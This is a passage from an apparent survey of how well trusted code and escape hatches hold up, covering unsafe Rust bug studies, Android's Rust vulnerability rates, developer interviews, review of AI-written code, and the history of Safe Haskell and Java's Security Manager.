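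These results are weak evidence of danger. By December 2024, maintainers had confirmed and fixed 28 of the bugs, but nobody had identified any as a security vulnerability. Nine of the 46 were memory leaks, which Rust counts as safe. McCormack and colleagues did not check whether any of the bugs affected the programs when compiled normally. Momeu and Sen note in *Agentic Discovery of Soundness Bugs in Safe Rust Bindings* (2026) that violations like the one in `flate2` do not corrupt memory with current compilers, and that Rust has not yet formally adopted the rules they break. A future compiler could still rely on those rules to optimize code, and the same source code might then fail.

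### Memory bugs that start in safe code

Foreign functions are only one use of Rust's escape hatches. *Understanding Memory and Thread Safety Practices and Issues in Real-World Rust Programs* (Qin, Chen and colleagues, 2020) collects 70 memory bugs and 100 concurrency bugs from five large Rust projects (two operating systems, a browser engine, a database and a blockchain client), five popular libraries and two public vulnerability databases. An extended version, *Understanding and Detecting Real-World Safety Issues in Rust*, sorts the memory bugs by where programmers fixed them and where the error took effect.

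| Fix made in | Error took effect in | Bugs | Most common type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe code | Unsafe code | 31 | Buffer overflow (17) |
| Unsafe code | Unsafe code | 23 | Use of a null pointer (12) |
| Unsafe code | Safe code | 15 | Reading uninitialized memory (7) |
| Safe code | Safe code | 1 | Use of freed memory |

All but one of the memory bugs involved unsafe code. The exception came from a very early version of Rust, and today's compiler would reject the code. This strongly supports the way Rust marks its escape hatches, since someone looking for memory corruption can skip any code that has no connection to an unsafe block.

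But the reviewer has to read more than the unsafe blocks, because programmers fixed 31 of those other 69 bugs in safe code. In a typical buffer overflow, safe code calculated a size or position incorrectly and unsafe code then used the result, much as in the `make_room` example.

Bugs that use freed memory can be harder to see. In one case, a function for signing data created a temporary object to hold the data, took its address, and passed the address to a C function inside an unsafe block. Rust frees a temporary object when the statement that created it ends, which in this case was just before the C call. The programmers fixed the bug by storing the object in a variable that lasted until the end of the function. They didn't change the C call, which was correct as long as the address was valid.

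In 26 of the bugs, the error took effect inside a function that offered a safe interface to unsafe code. The project's own programmers had written that function in 25 cases, and the other came from Rust's standard library. Qin and colleagues conclude that such homemade functions need careful review. The split may exaggerate the difference, though, because the team mostly searched the histories of individual projects.

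Rust's checks did much less to prevent other kinds of failure. Of the 100 concurrency bugs, 59 made a program hang, and all 59 were in safe code. Thirty of them happened when a thread tried to take a lock that it already held. Rust releases a lock automatically when the value that represents it goes out of scope, and programmers had misjudged when that would be. The extended version also covers 110 crashes caused by failed runtime checks, and almost all of the mistakes behind them were in safe code. A tool library written entirely in safe Rust could therefore still hang or crash an agent harness.

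### A function that no caller has misused

Qin and colleagues studied known bugs, and McCormack and colleagues ran existing tests. Neither method is good at finding an unsound function that everyone happens to use correctly, because soundness depends on every program the compiler would accept, including programs nobody has written.

Momeu and Sen give an example from `ssh2`, a crate that lets Rust programs use a C library for secure remote logins, libssh2. Its function `auth_methods` asks a server which login methods it accepts for a user, and returns the answer as a string. The function is marked safe. But the string it returns isn't a copy. It points into memory that belongs to libssh2, and libssh2 frees that memory the next time the program calls the function. This is enough to cause undefined behavior:

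```
let first = session.auth_methods("root")?;
let second = session.auth_methods("root")?;
println!("{first}");
```

The last line reads freed memory, although the program contains no unsafe code and the compiler accepts it. Most programs would have no reason to do this, because they would query the server once, choose a method and log in. A test of the library would probably do the same, so a search through existing programs might find no misuse.

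The function's type wrongly declares that the string stays valid for as long as the session exists, when it is valid only until the next call. The crate's developers could have returned a copy of the string. Alternatively, they could have required exclusive access to the session while the string is in use, and the compiler would then have rejected the second line.

A developer might reasonably give such a bug low priority in an ordinary library. It matters more in a library called by code from strangers or a language model, because an attacker can look for the sequence of calls that normal programs avoid.

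In *Characterizing Unsafe Code Encapsulation In Real-world Rust Systems*, Rao, Yang and Xu (2024) examined how much the safety of functions that call unsafe code depends on the rest of the program. They studied the Rust operating systems Asterinas, rCore, Theseus and Aero. They split each system into small units for review, each containing a safe function, an unsafe function it calls, and the constructors (functions that create objects) they depend on. In 329 of the 1,267 cases they classified, or about a quarter, the safe function did not check the values it passed to the unsafe one.

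A function without a check can still be sound. More than two thirds of these cases were methods, which work on an existing object whose constructor may have already checked the values. Of the ordinary functions without checks, 41.9% were functions that outside code could not reach. One of those, `panic_callback` in Theseus, takes a memory address from its caller and uses it without checking it. This is safe as long as every caller in the same module passes a valid address, but the compiler would also accept a new caller that passes an invalid one.

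Rao and colleagues also found that programmers often don't document what a caller must guarantee to use an unsafe function safely. By convention, Rust programmers state these conditions in a comment. In Asterinas, which a company develops, 31% of unsafe functions had no such comment, compared with 87% in the other three systems combined. None of rCore's 98 unsafe functions had one, so a reviewer would have to work out each function's conditions from its code before checking whether callers meet them.

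These figures describe how hard the code is to review. Rao and colleagues discuss a few functions that appear unsound, but they did not count the unsound functions in each system.

### Scanning a whole registry

Some kinds of unsound function follow patterns that a program can recognize. In 2021, Yechan Bae and other researchers presented Rudra, an analyzer that looks for three such patterns in Rust code. One is unsafe code that relies on the caller's code to behave consistently. For example, a function might get text from an object supplied by the caller, measure it, and then get the text again to copy it. Safe code can supply an object that returns a shorter text the second time, and the function would then read past the end.

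According to InfoQ (2021), Rudra scanned more than 43,000 packages in 6.5 hours and identified 264 new memory-safety bugs in 145 of them. The bugs had existed for more than three years on average, and some of the affected packages had extensive tests, including fuzzers, which run a program on many random inputs. Georgia Tech, where the researchers worked, reports that two of the bugs were in Rust's standard library and one was in the official `futures` package, so experienced developers make these mistakes too.

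The 145 packages were about 0.3% of those scanned. That is a minimum, since Rudra looks for only three patterns.

Rudra also shows how much the number of known bugs depends on who is looking for them. Reported vulnerabilities in Rust libraries rose from 26 in 2018 to 141 in 2021, which Red Hat Research Quarterly cites as evidence that developers struggle to write safe interfaces around unsafe code. But much of the increase may have come from Rudra, a single research project that found old bugs and had led to 112 security advisories by late 2021. The registry was also growing quickly in those years.

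Scanners have become more practical since Tan and Croft's study, in which more than 97% of the warnings from each existing tool were false. The detectors that Qin and colleagues built from their collection of bugs found 96 new bugs in Rust programs, including deadlocks and possible crashes, with only seven false alarms. Rust probably helps because its types give a scanner information that C code lacks. Analyzing two languages together is harder. Tan and Croft checked a sample of 139 warnings about C code, and for 22 of them they also had to read the Java code to decide whether the warning was real.

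### Rust in Android and Linux

The studies so far found bugs in trusted code but didn't compare it with the usual alternative for low-level software, which is writing the whole program in C or C++. The best evidence for that comparison comes from Google, which has been adding Rust to Android for several years. *Rust in Android* (Vander Stoep, 2025) reports that Google had found one potential memory-safety vulnerability in Android's roughly 5 million lines of Rust, or 0.2 per million lines. The historical figure for Android's C and C++ code is about 1,000 per million lines.

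About 4% of the Rust code, or roughly 200,000 lines, is inside unsafe blocks. If those lines were as error-prone as C or C++, they should have produced about 200 vulnerabilities. Vander Stoep isn't sure why the actual number is so much lower, but suggests three reasons: an unsafe block leaves most of Rust's checks on, programmers can reason about a small piece of code behind a safe interface, and reviewers pay extra attention to anything marked `unsafe`.

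The comparison has some weaknesses. Google is evaluating its own program, and a rate based on one vulnerability is imprecise. The Rust code is also young, since Google added very little before 2023. The bugs that Rudra found had gone unnoticed for more than three years on average, so Android's Rust probably contains undiscovered bugs too. But even if Google had missed 99 vulnerabilities for the one it found, the rate would be 20 per million lines, a fiftieth of the rate for C and C++.

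A more important limitation is that Google counts only vulnerabilities, and most unsound functions never lead to one. Its count would have included none of the 46 bugs in McCormack and colleagues' study.

The one bug Google found was a buffer overflow in CrabbyAVIF, a library for reading images, and Google fixed it before any public release. Rust's checks had not prevented the overflow, but Android's memory allocator, a separate layer below the language, puts protected pages around large blocks of memory. The overflow therefore caused a crash instead of silently corrupting memory, and an attacker could not have exploited it on a device with that allocator.

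The Hacker News (2025) reports that the number of memory-safety vulnerabilities in Android as a whole also fell, from 223 in 2019 to fewer than 50 by 2024. In 2025, according to Vander Stoep, they made up less than 20% of all Android vulnerabilities for the first time. The decline can't all be attributed to Rust, because these totals cover the whole platform and Google also uses other defenses. But it happened without Google rewriting most of the old code. Google mainly changed the language in which its programmers wrote new code.

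There is less evidence about Linux. Its Rust drivers use a layer of safe interfaces to reach the rest of the kernel, which is mostly C. Momeu and Sen searched that layer with an AI system that reported 15 findings, and the kernel's own memory-error detector confirmed eight of them. As in Java and in Rust's C bindings, the problems were in code that connects one language to another.

### Bugs that nobody looked for

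A bug study can show that certain mistakes happen, but not how many remain. Tan and Croft examined less than 5% of the native code in the Java Development Kit, and their scanners missed bugs even within that sample. Of the four buffer overflows they identified there, two scanners each missed one and the third missed two. In McCormack and colleagues' study, 61% of the tests stopped when they reached an operation that the tool didn't support and another 10% ran out of time, so fewer than a third produced a usable result.

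Studies based on old bug reports have a different gap, because they leave out bugs that nobody reported. Qin and colleagues searched the histories of software projects for terms such as "use-after-free" and "deadlock", so they found bugs that a programmer had noticed, understood and described in standard words. Their table is good evidence of how these known bugs were distributed between safe and unsafe code, but bugs that are hard to notice may be distributed differently.

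The Rust studies looked for memory errors, concurrency errors and crashes, but not for excess authority, which is the largest gap for agents. None checked whether a function meant for one folder could reach files elsewhere, and Android's rate of 0.2 per million lines would not include such a failure.

The Java studies came a little closer. Afonso and colleagues measured which permissions native code used, but not whether it used them correctly. Tan and Croft pointed out that C code can read an object's private data and perform operations that Java's sandbox would otherwise block. They did not check whether the native code in the Java Development Kit did either, so the three file races are the only bugs in their results that resemble a faulty `pathOK`.

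## Interviews and surveys of developers who write unsafe code

Bug studies show where trusted code went wrong, but they don't explain why developers wrote it or what convinced them that it was safe. Two research groups have asked Rust developers these questions. Most of those developers were careful with unsafe code, but relied much more on their own habits and judgment than on written rules.

### The two main studies

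Höltervennhoff, Klostermeyer and colleagues (2023), in *I wouldn’t want my unsafe code to run my pacemaker*, interviewed 26 developers for about an hour each between October 2021 and August 2022. Twenty-one came from GitHub, where the researchers had invited 250 people who had contributed unsafe code to well-known open-source projects. The others came from a freelancing site and personal contacts. The interviewers asked participants why they used unsafe code, how they tested and reviewed it, what policies their projects had, and whether unsafe code had ever caused a security incident. They report how many people gave each answer, but warn readers not to treat the numbers as statistics.

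*A Mixed Methods Study on the Implications of Unsafe Rust* (McCormack, Dougan and colleagues, 2024) focused on tools and foreign functions. McCormack also led the study that found 46 bugs in Rust libraries that call C. In mid-2023 the team interviewed 19 developers who regularly wrote unsafe code, and used the interviews to design an 85-question survey. They advertised it on Reddit, Rust forums and a newsletter, and kept 160 of the 368 responses after removing incomplete, ineligible and possibly fraudulent ones. One participant complained that Rust has no full specification, so anyone writing unsafe code today writes it "against the void", a phrase the paper used as its earlier title.

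### Reasons for using escape hatches

Respondents to the survey could pick one or more of three reasons for using unsafe code. Most (77%) said they knew of no safe alternative, 47% wanted code that ran faster or used less memory, and 18% found the unsafe version easier to write.

Developers often had no alternative to unsafe code because their program had to call another language. In the survey, 70% of respondents used unsafe code for this, mostly to call C or C++. All but one of the developers whom Höltervennhoff and colleagues interviewed also used it to call other languages. Rust's type system was another reason to use unsafe code. Thirteen of the interviewed developers mentioned data structures such as doubly linked lists, in which each element points to both of its neighbors. These are hard to build in safe Rust because every value must have a single owner.

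Survey respondents who gave "no safe alternative" as a reason for using unsafe code were reporting only that they weren't aware of one. Of these respondents, 14% were always certain that a safe version would be impossible. One interviewee admitted that there was probably a better way they hadn't thought of.

Among respondents who used unsafe code to improve performance, 46% measured its effect at least most of the time, while 36% did so only sometimes or never. Measuring can change how much unsafe code a developer decides to use. One interviewee tested three versions of a component and chose the one with a moderate amount of unsafe code, although the version with the most was fastest. Nine of the developers in the other study were satisfied with how well the compiler optimized safe code.

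Convenience was the least common reason, but it can lead developers to bypass a trusted library's protections. One participant used a Rust wrapper around a C font library, and the wrapper let programs hold references to font data only briefly. The participant knew that the data stayed in memory until the program ended, so they used `transmute`, an unsafe function that changes a value's type without checking it, to make the references last indefinitely. They called this "working around a bad API when you know that you can use it correctly". The workaround is safe only while the library keeps the data in memory, which a later version might not do.

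### How developers judged soundness

Developers mostly checked their unsafe code by reading and reasoning about it. In a Reddit survey by Evans and colleagues, 13 of 20 respondents said they read unsafe code very carefully until they were convinced it was correct. Eleven added runtime checks and ten wrote extra tests. Of the 26 developers in the pacemaker study, 16 tried to identify and enforce every condition their code depended on, and 22 put unsafe code behind safe interfaces.

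This reasoning can fail when it draws on experience with another language. Several interviewees in the study by McCormack and colleagues had trouble with `Box`, a Rust type that owns a piece of memory. Those with a background in C++ expected it to behave like a similar C++ type. But moving a `Box` invalidates any raw pointer to its contents, even though the contents stay at the same address. Of the survey respondents who had used `Box` in unsafe code, 17% had run into this problem.

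Ten of the 26 developers also wrongly believed that `unsafe` turns off some or all of the compiler's checks. It only permits a few extra operations. These ten seemed as cautious as the others, but Höltervennhoff and colleagues worry that developers with this belief may assume that tools can't check unsafe code, and so never try using them.

Twelve of the 26 interviewees were confident in their unsafe code or didn't worry much about it, while the rest were unsure or undecided. In the survey, 62% of those who had written safe interfaces around unsafe code said that Rust's type system met all the safety requirements at least most of the time, and 23% said it always did. McCormack and colleagues read these answers as a measure of certainty, but the answers may understate it, since an author can also make an interface sound with runtime checks. Still, several interviewees had doubts, including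 a library author who said that developers do their best, but "god knows if there's a hole in it".

Unsafe code that was correct when written can become incorrect if the rules change. One participant had written correct code using `Layout`, a type in Rust's standard library that describes the size and alignment of a piece of memory. Rust's developers later adjusted its safety requirements, and the same code then had undefined behavior. A trust label could likewise become outdated without any change to the code it describes.

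### Tools that developers used or avoided

Miri, the interpreter that detects undefined behavior, was the most popular bug-finding tool in the survey. Of the respondents, 61% had used it, compared with 44% for Valgrind, an older memory checker. However, 56% of those who had tried Miri ran their tests in it only sometimes or never. Its limitations had put off 62% of them, most often its lack of support for foreign functions. Miri was therefore least useful for checking calls to foreign functions, the task that most often led these developers to write unsafe code.

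One interviewee worked on a just-in-time compiler, which produces machine code while a program runs. The interviewee's team had assumed Miri was useless to them because it can't run such code. After someone found a vulnerability, they tried Miri on only the tests that didn't call foreign functions and learned that it would have caught the bug.

Developers were also wary of handwritten bindings. Among those who called foreign functions, 45% said they would definitely or probably trust handwritten bindings, compared with 79% for bindings generated by a tool. They had good reason to be wary, since all the incorrect bindings in the 46-bug study were handwritten.

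Only ten of the 160 respondents had used formal verification tools, which try to prove that code meets a specification. That share may be out of date, because few of these tools could handle unsafe code when the survey ran in 2023, and at least two have since added extensive support for it.

### Review was mostly a habit

Eighteen of the 26 developers said they looked more closely at unsafe code when reviewing changes, and half saw the keyword as marking places where serious bugs might occur. Very few had a written policy requiring this. Two worked on packages that used a compiler setting to reject unsafe code, much like the ban in parts of Tock's kernel. Three had mandatory safety comments or rules about interfaces. Formal policies were no more common in large teams than in small ones.

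Without a rule requiring it, extra care in reviewing unsafe code could lapse. One developer said that reviewers should pay more attention to unsafe code, but "we actually don't do that very well". Another had become lazy when reviewing large changes.

Developers were much less careful with other people's code. In the survey, 88% checked their dependencies' use of unsafe code only sometimes or never. About half had used some automated auditing tool, but the most popular, `cargo-audit`, only looks for vulnerabilities already reported. Sixteen of the 26 interviewees in the pacemaker study chose packages by reputation, usually the number of downloads. Thirteen deliberately used packages that contained unsafe code, often to avoid writing unsafe code themselves.

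This is sensible if someone has reviewed those packages, but a package's popularity is poor evidence that anyone has. Evans and colleagues report that the community discovered more than 100 unsound uses of `unsafe` in Actix, a popular web framework, only after a worried user wrote about them online. Six interviewees recalled what appears to be the same incident, which ended with the framework's developer leaving open source.

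### Comparing the answers with the code

Developers' survey answers differ most from what researchers found in code when the subject is documentation. In the survey, 90% of those who offered unsafe functions to other programmers said they documented the safety requirements at least most of the time. But Rao and colleagues found that comments stating these requirements were often missing in Rust operating systems. Part of the gap may come from internal functions, which the survey question didn't cover, and the two studies looked at different people's code. Even so, a reviewer shouldn't assume the comments exist.

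Surveys and code analysis also give different pictures of how much unsafe code involves foreign functions. Evans and colleagues asked 20 developers which unsafe operation they used, and 45% named calls to C functions. In the code the team examined, however, calls to unsafe Rust functions outnumbered calls to C almost three to one. These findings can both be true, because a developer may think of C as the reason for using `unsafe` while writing many more calls to low-level Rust functions. Qin and colleagues sorted a sample of unsafe operations by purpose, and their ranking was closer to what developers report, with 42% for working with other code and 22% for speed.

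Of the survey respondents who exposed unsafe functions, 61% said they did so only when the function had requirements that Rust's types couldn't express. Astrauskas and colleagues found that 36.1% of unsafe functions contained no unsafe operations, so their code didn't require the label. Many of these functions were machine-generated or had kept the label for historical reasons, but a function without unsafe operations can still have requirements that its caller must meet.

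Both the survey and the package counts suggest that unsafe code tends to stay in place. In the survey, 88% of respondents said they rewrote code to remove `unsafe` only sometimes or never, and Evans and colleagues found small changes when they recounted popular packages.

### Reviewing unsafe code written by AI

There seems to be no comparable study of people who review unsafe code written by AI. The nearest evidence concerns AI-written code in general. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) surveyed about 200 developers who use coding agents. Of these, 69% agreed that line-by-line review could not keep up with the agents' output, and 51% had difficulty spotting problems in code that looked plausible. In an experiment in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage* (2026), developers used security functions with help from Copilot, a coding assistant. Many didn't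 realize that their finished code was insecure, even though the researchers had told them that security would be evaluated. Subtle errors in unsafe code would probably be at least as hard to notice.

The Rust Project now has the kind of written rule that most interviewees lacked. Nelson (2026), in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy*, explains that polished code is no longer evidence that its author understood it, and that easier coding has worsened a shortage of reviewers. Under the Rust Compiler Development Guide's *Writing LLM-created code*, contributors must write safety comments and any code critical to soundness themselves, though they may use a language model to review that work.

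AI both wrote and reviewed code for Bun's translation into Rust. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun’s rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* quotes the project's written instructions, which prohibited using raw pointers merely to avoid compiler errors. At least two other instances of Claude reviewed each change, seeing only the new code and not the reasoning behind it. They caught a case in which the program gave a C library a `Box` to close later, but Rust freed the memory first. Sumner checked that the AI reviewers were catching such errors and read much of the code himself, but with more than a million added lines, he relied heavily on the reviewers and on Bun's tests. His account doesn't show how many soundness errors they missed.

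### Who took part

Both studies relied on volunteers, and people interested in unsafe code were probably more likely to respond. Most of Höltervennhoff and colleagues' interviewees came from open-source projects, and a large share lived in Europe. McCormack and colleagues consider their results a "best-case scenario" because their respondents were experienced and active in the Rust community. But nearly half of the survey respondents did not regularly write unsafe code, so some answers may describe what respondents intend to do more than what they do.

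Neither group tested whether participants' reasoning about their code was correct. None of the 26 developers in the pacemaker study had experienced a severe security incident from unsafe code, but that is weak evidence that their code was sound. Six described security-relevant bugs that they or others had found only after release, and one participant knew of a bug that had gone unnoticed for one to two years.

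The people who write tool libraries for agents may differ from these experts in experience and in the language they use. Python, for example, has no equivalent of `unsafe` to prompt a reviewer to look more closely. The questions in both studies were also mainly about memory safety and correctness, so the answers provide little information about how developers decide which files or accounts a caller should be able to reach.

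## How Safe Haskell and Java's controls fared over time

GHC has included Safe Haskell since 2011, and Java had a Security Manager from its first release in 1996. Both were meant to let a program run untrusted code while a smaller, trusted part of the program controlled what that code could do, and neither attracted many users. Haskell's developers have discussed removing Safe Haskell several times but still maintain it. Java's developers disabled the Security Manager in 2025 and are now adding different controls that require whoever launches a program to approve its use of dangerous features.

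### What `Safe` forbids

Terei, Mazières and colleagues argued in *Safe Haskell* (2012) that Haskell was already close to confining malicious code, because its types show which functions can have effects. A server could run a stranger's function if the function's type ruled out file access. But this works only if types are accurate and modules can hide their contents, and GHC guaranteed neither.

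Their example of an inaccurate type is a function `f` that adds the current time to a number. It reads the clock through `unsafePerformIO`, so it has the type of a pure function. Haskell programmers normally treat `let x = f 3 in x + x` and `f 3 + f 3` as interchangeable. Here the first expression reads the clock once and always gives an even number, while the second can read it twice and give an odd one.

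In another example, a module defines a list that accepts only numbers above a fixed minimum, and it hides the constructor so that other code can't skip the check. Terei and colleagues bypassed the check with generalized newtype deriving, an extension that copies a type's operations to a wrapper around that type. They made a wrapper for integers that reverses the usual order, filled a list with wrapped numbers, and converted the whole list back. The resulting list had a minimum of 1 but contained −5 and 0.

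The `Safe` label disables the features that make such tricks possible. Besides `unsafePerformIO` and Template Haskell, it forbids generalized newtype deriving and `unsafeCoerce`, which treats a value of one type as a value of any other. If a `Safe` module calls a C function, it must give the function an `IO` type, because GHC can't check whether C code is pure. Other restrictions stop an imported module from changing the meaning of code that doesn't use it.

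None of these rules covers files or networks. A `Safe` program can delete all of its user's files. Terei and colleagues allowed this deliberately, because each application needs its own security policy. `Safe` makes types reliable enough for a library such as `RIO` to enforce such a policy.

### What `Trustworthy` asserts, and who accepts it

Many useful libraries can't meet these rules. The `ByteString` library's ordinary functions, for example, behave like pure ones, but the library stores text as packed bytes and reads it by memory address. Its author can vouch for it with the `Trustworthy` label instead. When Terei and colleagues labeled GHC's own base library, about two thirds of its modules needed this label.

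GHC lets a `Safe` module import another module in two cases. The imported module can be `Safe` itself, if everything it imports also passes this test. Or it can be `Trustworthy`, if the user has declared its package trusted and every import that its author wrote as `import safe` instead of `import` passes the test.

Suppose a user trusts a package containing a `Trustworthy` module `M`. `M` imports `System.IO.Unsafe` in the ordinary way, so its author takes responsibility for using that module properly. `M` also imports a stranger's module, `Buggle`, with `import safe`. The author doesn't vouch for `Buggle`, so GHC has to check it. If `Buggle` is `Safe` and its own imports pass, the user doesn't need to trust the stranger's package.

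The first release of Safe Haskell always checked the user's list of trusted packages. When a library author marked some modules `Safe` and published them, builds would fail for people who had no interest in the feature, because their computers didn't list one of the library's dependencies as trusted. From version 7.4, GHC therefore ran the check only when the flag `-fpackage-trust` was on, and otherwise treated every package as trusted.

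Terei and colleagues argue that this change doesn't weaken the guarantees, because someone who cares about trust can turn the flag on when compiling the final program, and GHC will then check the whole chain of imports. That is correct, but the check protects only people who know about the flag. For everyone else, the decision about whom to trust moved from the user back to the author of each `Trustworthy` module.

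### How GHC infers safety

Most authors never label their modules. GHC checks whether an unlabeled module would compile as `Safe` with the package check off, and records it as safe if it would and unsafe if it wouldn't. It never infers `Trustworthy`. In 2012, about 27% of the modules on Hackage, Haskell's public package collection, passed without changes. Terei and colleagues expected the share to rise as authors adapted their code.

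GHC's safety inference can wrongly treat a module as safe in a library that limits authority. The code behind a restricted type like `RIO` often includes a privileged function that turns any `IO` action into a restricted one. If that function is type-safe, as it can be, GHC infers that its module is safe, and a plugin can import the function and escape the restriction. The library's author has to label the module `Unsafe` by hand.

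### Labels that changed when a dependency changed

An inferred label depends on other people's code. GHC's documentation gives the example of a `Safe` module `A` that imports an unlabeled module `B`. If someone adds an unsafe import to `B`, `A` stops compiling even though nobody has edited it. The documentation calls the inferred status "volatile".

Oleg, a developer who worked on Safe Haskell labels in several widely used libraries, wrote in 2021 that users could not count on modules that GHC had inferred to be safe to remain safe from one release to the next. He had mistakenly made such modules unsafe himself. Explicit labels happened to catch a similar change in the `time` library. He added two warnings to GHC, one for `Safe` modules that import a module whose safety is only inferred and one for modules with no Safe Haskell label, but both are off by default.

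In the example with `A` and `B`, the build fails, so no unsafe code gets through, which Lampson and colleagues would call fail-secure. But the check is too strict about harmless changes, and the failed build takes up the time of `A`'s author. This gives authors a reason to label everything `Trustworthy`, which is easy and moves their code out of the checked part. Oleg reported that the maintainer of one large family of packages had done this. Oleg considered it almost as bad as having no labels, because a reviewer then has to audit every module.

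GHC's warnings could also discourage developers from labeling their modules. Version 7.10 added a warning for `Trustworthy` modules that could be `Safe`, and included it in the standard set that many developers turn on. *Trustworthy is still nearly unusable*, a library maintainer's report in GHC's issue tracker, describes a module that imported `Data.Sequence`, a common container module that GHC inferred to be safe but that was not labeled `Safe`. Labeling the new module `Safe` triggered a warning about the inferred import, and labeling it `Trustworthy` triggered the warning that it could be `Safe`. Leaving it unlabeled passed the problem to whoever used the library next.

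The maintainer worked around this by writing an empty module, labeling it `Unsafe`, and importing it. GHC could then no longer infer that the importing module was safe, so it stopped recommending the stricter label. The code was still harmless, but users now had to take its safety on trust. A count of `Trustworthy` modules would include it, which is another reason to be careful with such counts.

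### Extensions that someone had to remember

`Safe` forbids a list of features. GHC regularly gains language extensions, and each one is available in `Safe` code unless a developer remembers to add it to the list. In *Deprecating Safe Haskell, or heavily investing in it?*, a message to GHC's developers, Hécate (2022) pointed out that they had missed `DerivingVia`, a more flexible relative of generalized newtype deriving that can break module boundaries in much the same way. GHC had offered it since 2018 but didn't forbid it in `Safe` code until May 2021.

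In 2012, Terei and colleagues tried compiling all of Hackage with the language restrictions of `Safe` but without its import rules. Of the packages that failed, 54% did so because of the older extension, generalized newtype deriving, and the team expected a future fix to make the ban on it unnecessary. GHC 7.8 did fix the hole in the type system, as *GeneralizedNewtypeDeriving is still not Safe* explains, but the fix protects a module's hidden invariants only if the author adds a special annotation to the type. Authors sometimes forget, so GHC still bans both extensions in `Safe` code.

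### Who relied on it in 2021

In April 2021, Richard Eisenberg, one of GHC's developers, asked on a Haskell mailing list whether anyone relied on Safe Haskell's guarantees (Eisenberg 2021). He explained that the feature needed hundreds or perhaps thousands of lines of delicate compiler code, which people with limited time had to understand and maintain. It was also unclear which guarantees GHC provided, and he cited open issue 9562 as evidence that GHC could not guarantee the absence of `unsafeCoerce`. With an equivalent of that function, a plugin could turn any `IO` action into an `RIO` action and ignore `pathOK`. Eisenberg expected to propose removing the feature unless users objected.

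Bertram Felgenhauer objected, citing lambdabot, a chat program that evaluates Haskell expressions typed by strangers. Lambdabot accepts only expressions whose results it can print, so it never runs an `IO` action directly, and Safe Haskell prevents a supposedly pure expression from running one in secret. Users can also add imports through a little-known command, but Safe Haskell rejects `System.IO.Unsafe`. By then, lambdabot also ran inside an operating-system sandbox, which Felgenhauer regarded as a second line of defense.

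Chris Smith had used Safe Haskell for about a year to run a server for students' programs. This had caused him "great anxiety" because he was never sure the server was safe. The server also needed extra checks at build time and careful monitoring of memory and processor use, which Safe Haskell doesn't limit. He now thought a virtual machine did the job far better.

Another developer, Andreas Källberg, was considering Safe Haskell as a defense against malicious packages. He had in mind an attack in which someone took over a JavaScript library and used it to steal from a bitcoin wallet. Tom Ellis replied that Safe Haskell was unlikely to help a program that ran any `IO` action from such a package, since `Safe` code can perform any `IO`. He said it would help only if the program accepted pure functions or a restricted type like `RIO`.

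Replies collected over a few days are weak evidence of how widely the feature was used. Companies that used it privately may not have answered, and Felgenhauer noted that people in a parallel discussion had described other uses. But if many security-sensitive systems had depended on the feature, the replies would probably have included more than one clear example from a public service. After sleeping on it, Felgenhauer became more critical. He still wanted to keep the feature for lambdabot, but thought it forced one definition of safety on every library author, including those who didn't care about it.

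On April 20, four days after his first message, Eisenberg said he had changed his mind and now thought Safe Haskell needed renovating as part of a larger effort on security. He compared Safe Haskell to a "slightly-crumbling earthen rampart" along two sides of a camp. He did not offer to lead the work. In another message, he argued that removing Safe Haskell would take a lot of work and that any successor would need a very similar system of trust. He suggested dropping inference instead, so that every module would start as unsafe. That would simplify the compiler and stop labels from changing silently, but many authors would have to add labels the compiler now infers.

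### Deprecate it or invest in it

The question came up again in December 2022, when Hécate asked GHC's developers to either deprecate Safe Haskell, keeping only a way to restrict `IO`, or put serious effort into fixing it. She rejected leaving things as they were because compiler developers and library maintainers kept complaining.

One complaint concerned the written policy on version numbers for Haskell packages, which defines breaking changes so that programmers know which updates are likely to be harmless. If a library's module goes from `Safe` to `Unsafe`, `Safe` programs that import it stop compiling. Terei and colleagues had said in 2012 that these labels were part of a package's versioning, but according to Hécate, the policy still didn't mention them ten years later, and maintainers argued about each case.

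Viktor Dukhovni, one of the harshest critics, argued that static checks are too fragile to confine hostile code in the same memory as trusted code. He preferred a hard separation, like the one between an operating system's kernel and ordinary programs, with only data passing between the two sides. He cited Java applets, small programs that ran inside web pages, as a similar attempt that failed after a long series of bypasses.

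Several people who ran strangers' code had similar doubts. In a thread on the Haskell community's forum with the same title as Hécate's message, the operator of TryHaskell, a website that has run visitors' code since 2010, described protecting the site with a fresh process for each expression, time and memory limits, and a short list of permitted imports. A teaching assistant who had helped run students' assignments for a couple of years wrote in the same thread that the staff searched the code for `coerce` and `unsafePerformIO`, but that neither had ever been a problem. Their main problem was infinite loops that GHC couldn't interrupt, which Safe Haskell doesn't address.

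A co-author of the 2012 paper, who also took part in the forum thread, still called Safe Haskell "a pretty good idea" but said it had never gained the users or enthusiasts that keep a feature alive after its inventors move on. The co-author thought it plausible to retire the feature. The 2012 paper had described Safe Haskell's low adoption as a starting point from which use would grow.

### The case for keeping it

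Smith thought the costs outweighed the benefits, but also that the critics had misunderstood the design. Replying to Hécate, he pointed out that restricted `IO` depends on the type rules some people wanted to drop, since a plugin that can break types can break out of `RIO`. He also rejected the claim that safety depends on library authors labeling their own code correctly. He argued that a label in the source can't break the guarantees, because the user decides separately which packages to trust.

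Smith's second point, which describes what a careful user could get from GHC, holds only when the package-trust check is on. By default, GHC accepts an author's `Trustworthy` label on its own, so the critics were right about how most people run the compiler.

The best argument for Safe Haskell is that it reduces the amount of code a person has to read. Felgenhauer told Eisenberg that, for lambdabot, he could install a package without trusting it after little review, and users could then import only the modules that GHC had inferred to be safe. For a trusted package, he could concentrate on the modules labeled `Trustworthy`, although he sometimes had to review everything they imported too. An operating-system sandbox doesn't show a reviewer which source code to check.

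Sandboxes also can't detect some kinds of misuse. Another participant in the 2021 discussion noted that a sandbox won't stop SQL injection, an attack in which text from a user changes the meaning of a database query. The attack uses a database connection that the program is allowed to use. A type that keeps user text separate from query text can prevent the attack if code can't bypass the type.

Iavor, a developer who answered Hécate, wanted to keep the checking but take the labels out of the source code. Each user would write a file listing the unsafe modules they trusted and the modules that ought to be safe as a result, and GHC would check the rest. Library authors would have no labels to maintain, and users with different concerns could use different files. But every user would have to decide what to trust, and the record of `-fpackage-trust` suggests that few would.

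These arguments make a stronger case for using Safe Haskell to help audit code than for relying on it alone to contain hostile code. Even lambdabot, its clearest public success, also used a sandbox.

### Safe Haskell in 2026

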